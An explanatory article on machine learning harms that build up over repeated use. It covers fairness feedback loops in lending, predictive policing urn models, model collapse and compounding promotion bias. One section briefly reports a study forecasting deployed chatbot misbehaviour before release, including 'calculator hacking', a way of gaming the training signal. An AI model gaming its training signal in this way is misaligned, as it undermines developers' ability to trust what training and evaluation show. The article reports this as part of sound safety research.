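# Monitoring and Correcting Machine Learning Harms That Build Up Over Time

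## Harms that appear only after repeated use

A machine learning model derives a rule from past examples and applies it to new cases. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, and hospitals use them to identify patients who need extra care. Developers normally test a model on stored data before deployment, when it starts to handle real cases. Some models pass every test and still do harm, because the harm builds up over many rounds of use. In a round, the system makes decisions and their effects occur before the next decisions are made.

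Take a lender with two groups of applicants, Blue and Green. The counts are invented.

| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Approved, would repay | 450 | 300 |
| Approved, would default | 50 | 60 |
| All approved | 500 | 360 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 36% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 75% | 75% |

Two common measures of fairness can be calculated from these counts. Demographic parity requires a lender to accept both groups at equal rates. It fails here, with a disparity (the measured difference between the groups) of 14 percentage points. Equal opportunity requires a lender to accept people who would succeed, in this case by repaying, at equal rates in each group. It holds exactly, since 450 out of 600 and 300 out of 400 are both 75%. A lender that had picked equal opportunity as its standard would find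 no disparity at launch. In practice, though, it would have to estimate the last row, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) uses a simple rule for updating a borrower's credit score. The score rises by one point after repayment, falls by one after default, and doesn't change after a rejection. In the first round, Blue's average score rises by (450 − 50)/1,000 = 0.40 points and Green's by (300 − 60)/1,000 = 0.24. If everyone comes back and the lender keeps approving the same proportions, the gap between the averages widens by 0.16 points a round, or 0.8 after five rounds, even though equal opportunity holds throughout. Green's scores are rising too, so whether this counts as harm depends on what a higher score does for a borrower. If it brings more approvals in the next round, Blue's lead itself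 starts to widen the gap. This is a feedback loop, a path by which a system's outputs alter its own later inputs or training data.

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates a much larger version of this story, with 12,000 men and 12,000 women whose starting differences in wealth were based on census income data. A repaid loan made the borrower richer, and people applied more often if their group was wealthier or had recently won approvals. The lender was a learning algorithm that optimized for profit, with a penalty for violating equal opportunity. It did well by that standard early on, and the gap in approval rates fell to 0.01. But the men started out richer and so applied more, filing four times as many applications as the women over the whole run. The share of women who received a loan in a given period peaked at around 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%. The final gap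 in wealth was about 1,087, close to the 1,181 produced by a lender with no fairness penalty. Equal opportunity constrains whom the lender approves among the people who apply, so it does not help those who have stopped applying. This mechanism carries over outside the simulation, but the sizes of the numbers mean little there because the researchers wrote the rules for how people respond.

### Why the harm shows late

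Feedback is only one reason a launch test can miss a harm. An effect can also be too small or too rare for the test to detect, or the outside world can change while the system stays the same. Better testing before launch helps a great deal with small effects, somewhat with feedback, and hardly at all with a changing world.

Small tests can miss rare harms. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 requests. A test of 10,000 requests will find nothing about nine times out of ten, yet a billion requests will produce some 10,000 dangerous answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how a model can look safe in a small beta test but reveal dangerous information somewhere in billions of requests. Small tests can also miss differences between groups. With the numbers of applicants in the table above, the margin of error on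 the equal opportunity gap is about 5.5 points either way, and a standard significance test would miss a true gap of five points more often than not. The calculation includes only applicants who would repay, so its sample is smaller than the total number of applicants. In *KAISEN*, a study of fairness audits on synthetic medical data, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) warn that a clean audit has at least three possible explanations, which look identical in the printed result: the disparity may be absent, the audit may have examined the wrong features, or the group may have been too small for the test to detect a disparity.

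More data and more realistic tests help here. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real, de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They counted misbehaviour in these replies and compared the rates with those after release. Across 60 pairings of a type of misbehaviour with a model release, predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, they set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at roughly three in 100,000, far below what a small handwritten test could detect.

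For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no better than the naive guess that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The researchers predicted "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training signal, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the live one, which engineers could presumably reduce. A more important limit for cumulative harm is that the method replays conversations users had with an older model and generates a single new reply, so it may not capture how users and a new model adapt to each other. Preliminary trials with several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, but they covered far less interaction than months of use would.

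Feedback is harder to test for, because the data that would reveal it do not exist before launch. In *ML-fairness-gym*, a Google Research article about a simulation tool, Srinivasan (2020) identifies two problems with the usual practice of testing on held-out historical data. The data may omit people the old system turned away, and they cannot reflect how the new system's decisions will change the population it later evaluates. A larger sample of the same records fixes neither problem. Palit and colleagues point out that measuring long-term harm to a protected group through a live experiment would mean deploying rules that one expects to fail, which is hard to defend ethically and raises problems under fair-lending law. Simulation is the remaining option, but its accuracy depends on its assumptions about how people respond.

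The world can also change for reasons unrelated to the system. *Emerging algorithmic bias* tracked models that predicted death, pneumonia and readmission to hospital within 30 days of surgery. The researchers trained the models on 2013 records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on 1,739,666 surgical cases in total. The gaps in performance between racial groups and between the sexes changed over the years. The models do not appear to have influenced anyone's care, so this is a fairly clear example of a change that the system did not cause. A launch test in 2013 could not have included the patients of 2020. Developers can test a model trained on older data on newer data, which gives some idea of how fast such changes tend to happen, but not of what will happen next.

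Deployed systems often have several of these problems at once. The gap between groups in a lender's approval rates may widen partly because its own rejections discourage applicants and partly because a recession hits one group harder. It isn't possible to determine from the approval figures alone how much each contributed.

### From snapshots to sequences

For a long time, most research on fairness in machine learning examined decisions at a single point in time. In *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023) connect this with the field's origins in work on predictive systems, which treat each decision separately, an approach called myopic decision making. A largely separate community studied planning, and the two exchanged few ideas. The standard tool in planning is the Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which every action earns a reward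 and also moves the world into a new state.

*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey by Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025), is the broadest account of how fairness research came to study sequences of decisions. It defines static fairness as fairness by a fixed criterion, assuming that the system and environment stay constant, and long-term fairness as reaching and keeping fairness over a period. According to the survey, the subject began with pipelines, such as hiring in which an employer draws up a shortlist and then chooses from it. Researchers went on to study decisions that change the population. Two influential examples from 2018 are an analysis of predictive policing, in which patrols produce the reports that justify more patrols, and *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, which found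 that a rule meant to help a group of borrowers can hurt them.

The survey sorts the field into four problem settings, which overlap a good deal:

- **Dynamic modelling** covers repeated decisions in an environment that evolves, and most of the research belongs here.
- **Delayed impact** covers consequences that take time to become visible.
- **Performative prediction** covers predictions that influence the outcomes they are about.
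- **Distribution shift** covers cases where the data after launch differ from the training data, for instance because the economy has changed.

Enforcing a static fairness rule in every round can fail to produce long-term fairness, for a purely arithmetical reason that Srinivasan gives. Suppose a lender approves 50% of qualified applicants, meaning those who would repay, in year one and 90% in year two, with the same rates for both groups. Blue has 100 qualified applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, while Green has 300 and then 100. Over the two years, Blue gets 320 approvals out of 400, or 80%, and Green gets 240 out of 400, or 60%. The lender satisfied equal opportunity in each year but not over the whole period, because most of Green's qualified applicants applied in the year with the lower approval rate. Gohar and colleagues describe a measure that avoids this problem, the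 long-term benefit rate, which divides the total number of qualified people accepted over the whole period by the total number of qualified people.

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, observes that many fairness audits examine a model's outputs at a single point in time and so overlook small biases that grow. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) likewise describes the research in its area as largely static or limited to short time horizons. Many methods built for long sequences of decisions rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Gohar and colleagues consider that this approach needs too much data for many real settings. They also list the tension between being fair at each step and being fair in total as an open problem.

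### Choosing once or continuing to watch

Static evaluation goes together with one-shot design, in which developers choose a model and its safeguards once, using data gathered before release, and leave them fixed. This is common practice, and there are decent reasons for it. It is cheap because the developer pays for one evaluation and needs no staff to collect outcomes for years afterwards. Responsibility is clear because the version someone approved is the version still running. Certification is easier because an auditor can vouch for a fixed model, whereas a certificate for a model that changes every month is soon out of date. Changing a model later also carries risks. In the veterans' surgery data, updating the models sometimes restored fairness between groups and sometimes widened the gaps.

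Researchers have another reason to stick to static data. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) note in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that the alternatives require either knowledge of how decisions change people, which can be very complex, or random experiments, which in bail hearings would mean deciding at random who goes free. Yet their own results suggest that relying on static data can lead to poor choices. They took lending rules that were each the best available compromise between the lender's losses and fairness to applicants on pre-launch data, then scored each rule again on the population it would create. On US credit score data, counting only the costs of loans made, they found that the rules that gave fairness a small weight were no longer good compromises, because a fairer rule would have left one side better off and neither side worse off. This result again depends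 on assumptions about how repayment and default change credit scores.

The alternative to one-shot design includes monitoring, staged release and correction. Monitoring means tracking a system's decisions and outcomes as they arrive and using them to update an estimate of harm. Staged release means expanding a system's use or autonomy in steps, each allowed only if the previous step met set conditions. Correction means changing the model, its decision rule or its surroundings in response to what monitoring has found. All three cost money, and monitoring can raise false alarms.

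The Eutopia simulation offers some support both for choosing a better target before launch and for making adjustments during deployment. When Palit and colleagues penalized the lender for the gap in wealth rather than the gap in approvals, the final wealth gap shrank from about 1,087 to 46.5, and the lender kept roughly two thirds of the maximum profit. The weight on that penalty also kept adjusting throughout the deployment, whereas under equal opportunity the penalty's weight fell to almost nothing once approval rates had evened out. Two other lenders that aimed at wealth, one at the total and one at the poorer group's average, still ended with large gaps, so a target defined on outcomes was not enough by itself.

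## Tracing how decisions return as training data

Forecasting or measuring a cumulative harm first requires knowing how a system's decisions could affect the data it receives later. The easiest way to find out is to draw a diagram. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) offers a template from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time.

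The template starts when a person enters the process, for example by applying for a loan. The lender can't directly observe the person's real characteristics, such as the ability to repay, but it has recorded features, such as a credit score, which the model turns into a prediction. The lender decides, an outcome follows, and the features and the outcome may join the training data for the next model. After writing down these steps, the analyst checks which ones the decision changes and draws an arrow from the decision to each of them. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers and found five kinds of arrow.

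| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the process | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Representation |
| Individual | People's real characteristics | Recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions | Historical |
| Feature | The recorded characteristics | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | Measurement |
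| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns about the skills of the people it hired and nobody else | Representation |
| Outcome | The outcome itself | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default | Measurement |

Representation bias means that the data under-represent part of the population. Measurement bias means that a recorded quantity is a less accurate proxy for the quantity of interest in some groups than in others. Historical bias is harder to spot because the data can be accurate, but they describe people whom earlier unfair decisions have changed.

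Lending can contain all five loops at once. In the example of Blue and Green borrowers, the rule that moved credit scores up and down created a feature loop. The women who stopped applying in the Eutopia simulation were part of a sampling loop. A lender that charges risky applicants more interest adds an outcome loop if it later uses their defaults to train or check its model. A lender also sees repayment only among the people it approved, a problem known as selective labels, and retraining on those cases creates an ML model loop.

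Individual loops are easily mistaken for feature loops, and the two need different corrections. Suppose a college publishes its admission rule and applicants' test scores rise. If the applicants learned more, the scores are still a good measure, but if they only practised the test, the college needs a different one. Pagan and colleagues point out that many papers blur this distinction, assuming that a decision changes people's real qualifications when the researchers often mean only the recorded ones.

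A feedback loop isn't always harmful. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that decides whether to recommend a video to 1,000 users in two groups. In one version, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the feature loop gradually removed the error as clicks came in. In another version, users who didn't get the recommendation left, and their replacements tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps. The researchers chose the starting conditions to illustrate each loop, so these numbers don't predict what would happen on real platforms, but they do show that you can't tell from an arrow on the diagram whether a bias will grow or shrink.

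### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing is the best-known feedback loop in machine learning. Software forecasts where crime will occur, police patrol there, and the incidents they find become data for the next forecast. In 2016, Lum and Isaac simulated the commercial system PredPol on drug crime in Oakland, California, and showed that this loop could go wrong. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the problem mathematically. It was published in 2018 in the proceedings of the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency.

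Their model has one officer and two areas, A and B. It represents the incident records as an urn, with a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer goes to the matching area. If the officer finds an incident there, another ball of that colour goes in. Patrols therefore follow past records, which grow only when a patrol finds an incident.

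A short derivation shows what happens. Let A and B also stand for the number of incidents on record in each area, and let a and b be the chances that a visit to each finds an incident. On average, one day adds

- a × A/(A + B) incidents to A's record, and
- b × B/(A + B) incidents to B's record.

Dividing each line by the size of the record gives proportional growth of a/(A + B) for A and b/(A + B) for B. So whenever A's record grows by 1%, B's grows by b/a times 1%. Compounding this from starting records A₀ and B₀ gives

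B/B₀ = (A/A₀)^(b/a)

B's record grows as A's record raised to the power b/a. With 100 records in each area and discovery rates of a = 11% in A and b = 10% in B, the exponent is 10/11, or about 0.91.

| Growth of A's record | Records in A | Records in B | A's share | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 811 | 55% | 15,000 |
| 100-fold | 10,000 | 6,579 | 60% | 155,000 |
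| 10,000-fold | 1,000,000 | 433,000 | 70% | 13 million |

A's true share of the crime is 11/21, or 52.4%. Its share of the recorded crime passes that figure early on and keeps climbing. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the limit A gets every patrol, however small the difference in rates. The derivation above uses averages and ignores random variation, which is reasonable when the records are this large. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (2024) proves convergence results for a wide class of urns, including those where the number of balls added is random, as it is here.

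When the rates are equal, the exponent is 1 and the two records keep their starting ratio on average. A's final share then depends on the starting counts and early luck. It is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on those counts. With 100 records each, A's final share will usually be between 43% and 57%. With 150 for A and 50 for the other area, it will be around 75%, although crime is equally common in both. More patrols don't correct this, because the system has no way to detect that its starting records were misleading.

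The speed of this loop gets less attention than its limit. At one visit a day, the hundredfold growth in the table would take over 400 years, and at 100 visits a day about four. For A's share to reach 90%, its record would have to grow about 31-billion-fold. Discarding old records makes the loop much faster. If the system discards enough to keep the total near 200, the same averaged calculation gives A 90% after about 44,000 visits, because recent patrols then supply most of the data. PredPol also uses a limited span of past records. Ensign and colleagues simulated this by giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed each round, and set the starting counts and rates from Oakland data. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged on sending every patrol to the area with the most recorded incidents, although that area had 56.7% of the crime in the two areas.

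Whether the result is harmful depends partly on the goal. Ensign and colleagues assume that an area's share of police should match its share of crime. A department that wanted only to find as many incidents as possible would do best in this model by sending every officer to A. The people of A would then face all of the patrols because the crime rate there is one percentage point higher.

Real systems also use residents' crime reports, which arrive whether or not anyone patrols. This helps a great deal if people report crime at its true rate everywhere. In the example of 11% and 10%, giving equal weight to reported crimes and crimes found on patrol lowers A's long-run share from 100% to 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. This is a strong assumption, though. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an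 earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which models predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims report less. Some offences produce few reports anywhere. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that arrests are a particularly poor proxy for offending when police discover the offence themselves, for example through a stop and search.

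### Discounting what frequent patrols find

As a repair, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incidents that patrols find, with a larger share discarded where patrols are more frequent. If 90% of patrols go to A, the system ignores 90% of the incidents they find there and 10% of those they find in B. An incident in A then enters the record with probability (A's share of patrols) × a × (B's share), and an incident in B with probability (B's share) × b × (A's share). Both products contain both shares, so the shares cancel and new records accumulate in the ratio a to b. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people whom they were more likely to sample.

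Because the repair only filters the inputs, it works without access to the forecasting software. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol in 300 simulated runs of a year each. Without the filter, the predicted rates varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the true ones. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the true rates. However, if crime is equally common in both areas and patrols are split 90 to 10, the filter removes 82% of the incidents officers find. Weighting the incidents instead would keep them all, but the few found in B would then have large weights.

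The repair depends on several assumptions. The department must know how likely each area was to be patrolled, and every area must have some chance of a patrol. Patrols must not change how much crime there is. The most doubtful assumption is that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers in A stop more people for the same behaviour, the filtered record will settle on the ratio of recorded incidents, and the correction will not remove the bias in their conduct. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution may fail once discovered and reported incidents stop tracking true crime.

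### A simulation of Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues studied these ideas in a more realistic setting, using police records from Baltimore. They compared PredPol with kernel density estimation (KDE), a simpler method that maps where past crimes cluster. They used KDE to represent traditional hot spots policing. One version of KDE used the last month of crime data, while the other started with a year of data and kept all of it. They ran each method in eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all types or only aggravated assault) and whether residents reported any crimes. Each simulation covered 300 days from January 1, 2019, and they repeated it 20 times.

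Every day, the method under test allocated officers to neighbourhoods, and the simulation determined which of that day's real crimes they detected. One officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the neighbourhood, two had 75% and three had 87.5%. In the settings with reports, each crime also had a 40% chance of being reported to the police. Detected and reported crimes then went into the next day's data.

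On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in average share of police in five settings, and the smallest gap in police relative to crime in six. But its disparities grew more often.

| Settings (out of 8) in which the gap widened | PredPol | KDE, one month | KDE, long history |
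|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The ranking on accuracy changed over time too. PredPol was the most accurate method in half of the eight settings on the first day, but by the last day KDE with a long history was the most accurate in six. A city that compared the methods only at launch could have missed this change. The result also fits the urn calculation, in which a longer memory slows the feedback loop.

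The Baltimore results differ from the simple urn model in a few ways. In the urn, the gap between unequal areas moves steadily in one direction, but some racial gaps in Baltimore narrowed for a time when patrols were drifting towards the group that had started with fewer police. A longer run might have shown the gap close and then reopen with that group more heavily policed. The direction of the drift also depended on the data. With aggravated assaults alone, PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods, but with all crimes it shifted them towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, contrary to what Lum and Isaac had found in Oakland. In Baltimore, each additional officer in the same place also adds less detection than the last, which should weaken the loop compared with the urn.

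Real crime patterns also changed during the 300 days, so the study can't cleanly separate feedback from seasonal change. It treats the police database as a complete record of crime, although past patrols helped to create it, and it assumes that patrols don't deter crime. There is little evidence from actual deployments. Semsar and colleagues mention a randomized trial in Los Angeles that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when analysts chose the hot spots and days when an algorithm did. The trial is useful evidence about the algorithm's immediate effect, but it did not examine the effects of prolonged feedback.

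### Models that learn from other models

Text and images generated by a model can return as training data in a similar way. People publish them, developers collect them from the web, and the next model learns from them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones, so the amount that enters a training set depends on which pages a developer collects.

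Earlier research had shown that models trained repeatedly on generated data lose the rare cases first and eventually produce poor, uniform output, a process called model collapse. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied how this affects minority groups. They use the term model-induced distribution shift for any change that earlier models cause in the data, including model collapse and the feedback loops in policing and lending.

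The experiments used two kinds of chain. In the first, each classifier (a model that assigns labels) learned from the previous classifier's labels. In the second, each image generator also learned from the previous generator's images. The experiments used two sets of digit images, coloured to create artificial groups, and two sets of face photographs. The digit chains ran for 40 generations and the face chains for five to ten.

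In the classifier chains, accuracy on the digits fell by 10–15% over the 40 generations. On the harder digit set, two measures of disparity rose by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1: the gap in demographic parity, and equalized odds, which takes the larger of the groups' gaps in true positive and false positive rates. Adding a chain of generators did more damage. The images stopped being useful for training after 15 generations on one digit set, after five on the other, and within five on the faces. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the minority group eventually vanished from the generated images. The CelebA results are weak evidence that harm builds up gradually, because the first generator already misrepresented the original photographs and classifiers performed close to chance from the start.

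A developer could easily miss this decline. When Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier against labels from its predecessor, it appeared nearly 100% accurate with almost no disparity. The errors showed up only when they scored it against the original human data. An organisation that uses last year's model to label this year's test set would have the same problem.

The proposed remedy, an algorithm called STAR, draws on algorithmic reparation, the idea that a system should redress past discrimination rather than treat existing data as neutral. For each training batch, STAR draws 25% more examples than it needs (33% for one dataset) and picks from them to fill equal quotas for every combination of group and label. If a category runs short, it fills the gap with random examples. In the classifier chains, STAR reduced disparities on three of the four datasets. It failed on FairFace, a collection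 of faces chosen for its racial balance, because the generator produced too few usable images of most races to fill the quotas. In the generator chains, STAR generally worked better when applied to the generators than to the classifiers, though accuracy fell somewhat. The equal quotas also conflicted with other measures of fairness. On one digit dataset, equalized odds got worse after generation 15 while demographic parity kept improving.

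Mixing in real data was a simpler remedy, and the decline was much slower when half of the training data was real. As Wyllie and colleagues say, the chains without real data are a worst case, because all of the synthetic data came from the immediately preceding model. The web, by contrast, is a mixture of human text and the output of many models.

Language models show a related pattern. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had it write new biographies and trained it further on those, repeating the process for five rounds. Their bias index measured how much the model's rate of correctly recognising people's professions differed between men and women. When each synthetic biography began with the opening words of a real one, the index rose from 13.18 to 19.38. The model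 became worse at recognising male nurses and female professors, for instance, so it was exaggerating associations already in the human text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this kind of exaggeration happens because generative models over-produce the most common patterns in their training data, so a model trained on their output learns from a distorted version of that data.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before ordinary measures reveal a problem. The early results support this. After one round, the bias index had risen to 15.84, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had barely moved (42.14 to 41.97). But by round five MMLU had fallen to 32.08, a drop any developer would notice. They also cite perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which improved throughout. However, they calculated it on each round's own training data,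 and a model's own writing may be easier to predict. A falling bias index can also be misleading. In a version where the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the index peaked at 18.82 in round two and fell to 13.45 by round five, when the MMLU score was about what random guessing would produce.

Restarting from the same initial model each round, and using the latest model only to write the biographies, slowed the growth in bias but did not stop it. The index reached 17.92 after five rounds. These results come from one small model and one dataset, and larger models may behave differently.

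Other researchers have tried to slow model collapse. *ForTIFAI* (2025) changes training to ignore words that the model already predicts with high confidence, and reports that models then tolerate over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapse. Another common approach is to keep only synthetic examples that resemble real data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can hasten collapse when the real data are incomplete. For example, a hospital that selects examples resembling its own patients will discard the kinds of patient it rarely sees. Building a shared reference from several institutions, without pooling their raw records, reduced the loss of diversity. Delaying collapse doesn't necessarily delay bias, which can grow while a model still seems to work well.

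### Questions to ask about a new system

A hospital might use a model to predict which patients will deteriorate, so that nurses can give them extra attention. If the attention works, fewer of those patients deteriorate. A new model trained on the results may then underestimate the risk to similar patients, and the hospital may withdraw the care that kept such patients well. Answering the following questions would reveal this loop and the others in this section.

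- Who no longer enters the process because of earlier decisions? Comparing applicants or users with everyone eligible can reveal a sampling loop that the system's own records would hide.
- Does a decision change people, or only what the records say about them? Either change can affect the next decision even if nobody ever retrains the model.
- What had to happen for a given training example to exist? If it required an approval, a patrol or a hire, the data leave out everyone who got the opposite decision.
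- Could the decision have changed the outcome that the model is supposed to predict? In the hospital, the records need to show who received extra care, or the next model can't take it into account.
- Did another model write the training text or supply the labels, and does the test set come from the same source?
- How soon do decisions return as data, and how long does the system keep old records? A model that retrains daily on the last six months can drift much faster than one that retrains yearly on a decade of data.
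- Which data would be the same if the system had never run? Surveys of crime victims and text from before generative AI are possible sources, and if there are none, someone has to plan how to collect such data before launch.

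## Working out whether a small difference will grow

A diagram of feedback loops shows where a gap between groups could grow, but not whether it will. Some small gaps disappear within a few rounds, some last for decades, and some widen until one group has almost vanished from the system. Simple arithmetic helps tell these cases apart. In the simplest case, people go through several selections in a row, without any feedback.

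### The same small penalty, several times over

Suppose 50% of men and 48% of women pass each stage of a career. The proportion of women who get through is 0.96 times that of men after one stage, and 0.96 to the eighth power, or about 0.72, times that of men after eight. Out of 100,000 men and 100,000 women, 391 men and 282 women get through all eight stages, so women make up 42% of those at the top. An auditor who examined a single stage with 1,000 candidates of each sex would usually find no statistically significant difference.

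Whether this gap has grown depends on the measure. The difference between the proportions of male and female starters who remain fell from 2 percentage points after the first stage to 0.11 after the eighth, because hardly anyone of either sex is left. The ratio is more informative about who ends up in the top jobs.

The calculation assumes that women face the same penalty at every stage. If only the first stage is biased, the ratio stays at 0.96 however many fair stages follow. It may recover a little, since women who had to meet a higher standard will be stronger on average than the men who passed.

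Martell, Lane and Emrich (1996) simulated this kind of compounding in *Male-Female Differences*. Their company had eight levels and started with equal numbers of men and women. Everyone had a performance score, with a small bonus added to men's scores. In each round, some people left at random, the highest scorers from the level below took their places, and new recruits joined at the bottom. The simulation ran until everyone in the original workforce had left. Women then held 35% of the top jobs when sex explained 1% of the variation in scores, and 29% when it explained 5%.

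That 1% is the share of the variation in scores explained by gender. *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of research on women faculty of colour, incorrectly describes it as a 1% downgrade to women's evaluations. Explaining 1% of the variation takes a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation between men's and women's average scores, enough for a randomly chosen man to outscore a randomly chosen woman 56% of the time. The effect of this small difference on promotions depends on how selective the company is. If the pool has equal numbers of men and women and scores follow a bell curve, women would get 46% of the promotions if the company promoted the top half, 41% if it promoted the top tenth and 37% if it promoted the top hundredth, so one very strict selection can reduce women's share almost as much as eight moderate ones.

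In later simulations, the effect of a small bias also depended on the company's size and structure. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) modelled companies with between 757 and 27,531 managers. Smaller companies kept more women in the upper levels, partly because there were fewer promotions between the bottom and the top. Even a 5% bias left the share of women in the upper levels above 17%, the figure the simulations were meant to reproduce. Separating line jobs, which run the business, from staff jobs, which support it, reduced the share of chief executives who were women to between 5% and 10%.

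In *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) replicated the 1996 simulation and found that its result requires decades of typical promotion cycles, a constant difference in average ratings, and a low, random rate of departures. The effect was weaker when more people left, or when leaving depended more on performance. Differences in the spread of men's and women's scores often mattered more than differences in the averages. This is plausible, because if the averages are equal but men's scores have a 20% larger standard deviation, women make up only 24% of the top 1%. Meldgin and colleagues suggest that developing talent and recognising high performers might do more for women at the top than programmes to reduce bias in evaluations, though this too rests on a simulation.

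The assumption of a constant bias may fit scoring software better than the managers it was meant to describe. Managers change, and their prejudices differ, but a fixed model that underrates some candidates will underrate them in the same way at every stage and at every employer that uses it.

Working backwards from a gap to its cause is harder. Bullinaria (2018), in *Agent-Based Models of Gender Inequalities in Career Progression*, warns that simulations with radically different assumptions can often fit the same real data equally well. He ran his own simulations for 10,000 simulated years to be sure they had stopped changing, and notes that a run of realistic length may end while the imbalance is still changing. A gap measured in a real profession could likewise still be growing or shrinking.

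### How much of a gap carries over

With feedback, the gap in one round affects the gap in the next. In the simplest case,

next gap = carry-over × present gap + new bias

The carry-over is the proportion of the current gap that remains in the next round, and the new bias is the amount each round adds by itself. The table shows how different carry-overs affect an existing gap of 10 points, and then a gap that starts at zero with 1 point added each round.

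| Carry-over | Gap of 10, no new bias: after 20 rounds | New bias of 1 a round: after 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.0 | 20 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 67 | 6.1 | 57 | No limit |

A fixed point is a state that repeated rounds leave unchanged. It is stable if small departures from it die out, which here requires a carry-over below 1. The gap then settles at the bias added each round divided by (1 − carry-over). With a carry-over of 0.9, a bias of 1 point a round produces a lasting gap of 10 points, even though the system is stable. The credit scores of the Blue and Green borrowers had a carry-over of 1 because past gains stayed on the record, so their gap widened by the same amount every round.

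It is hard to tell from the early rounds how much a gap will grow. After five rounds, the gaps in the last three rows are 4.1, 5.0 and 6.1, which are too close to tell apart reliably in noisy data. By round 20 they are 8.8, 20 and 57. Real gaps also have limits, since a group's share of anything can't fall below zero, and the carry-over usually changes as the gap grows.

### When retraining settles down

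Feedback can also run through retraining, with each new model changing the data for the next. The technical term for a deployed prediction's effect on the outcome or population it predicts is performativity. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a condition under which repeated retraining is certain to settle:

sensitivity < curvature / smoothness

- **Sensitivity** is how far the population's data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit.
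- **Curvature** is how sharply the training loss, the measure of error that training minimises, bends upwards around its lowest point. With a lot of curvature, the data pin the best model down firmly.
- **Smoothness** is a limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change, including when the data change. Confusingly, a larger number means a less smooth loss.

Suppose two versions of the model differ by one unit. The data they produce then differ by at most the sensitivity. This changes the slope of the loss by at most sensitivity × smoothness, which moves the best-fitting model by at most sensitivity × smoothness / curvature. If this last quantity, a carry-over, is below 1, each retraining brings the two versions closer together, and they end up at the same fixed point.

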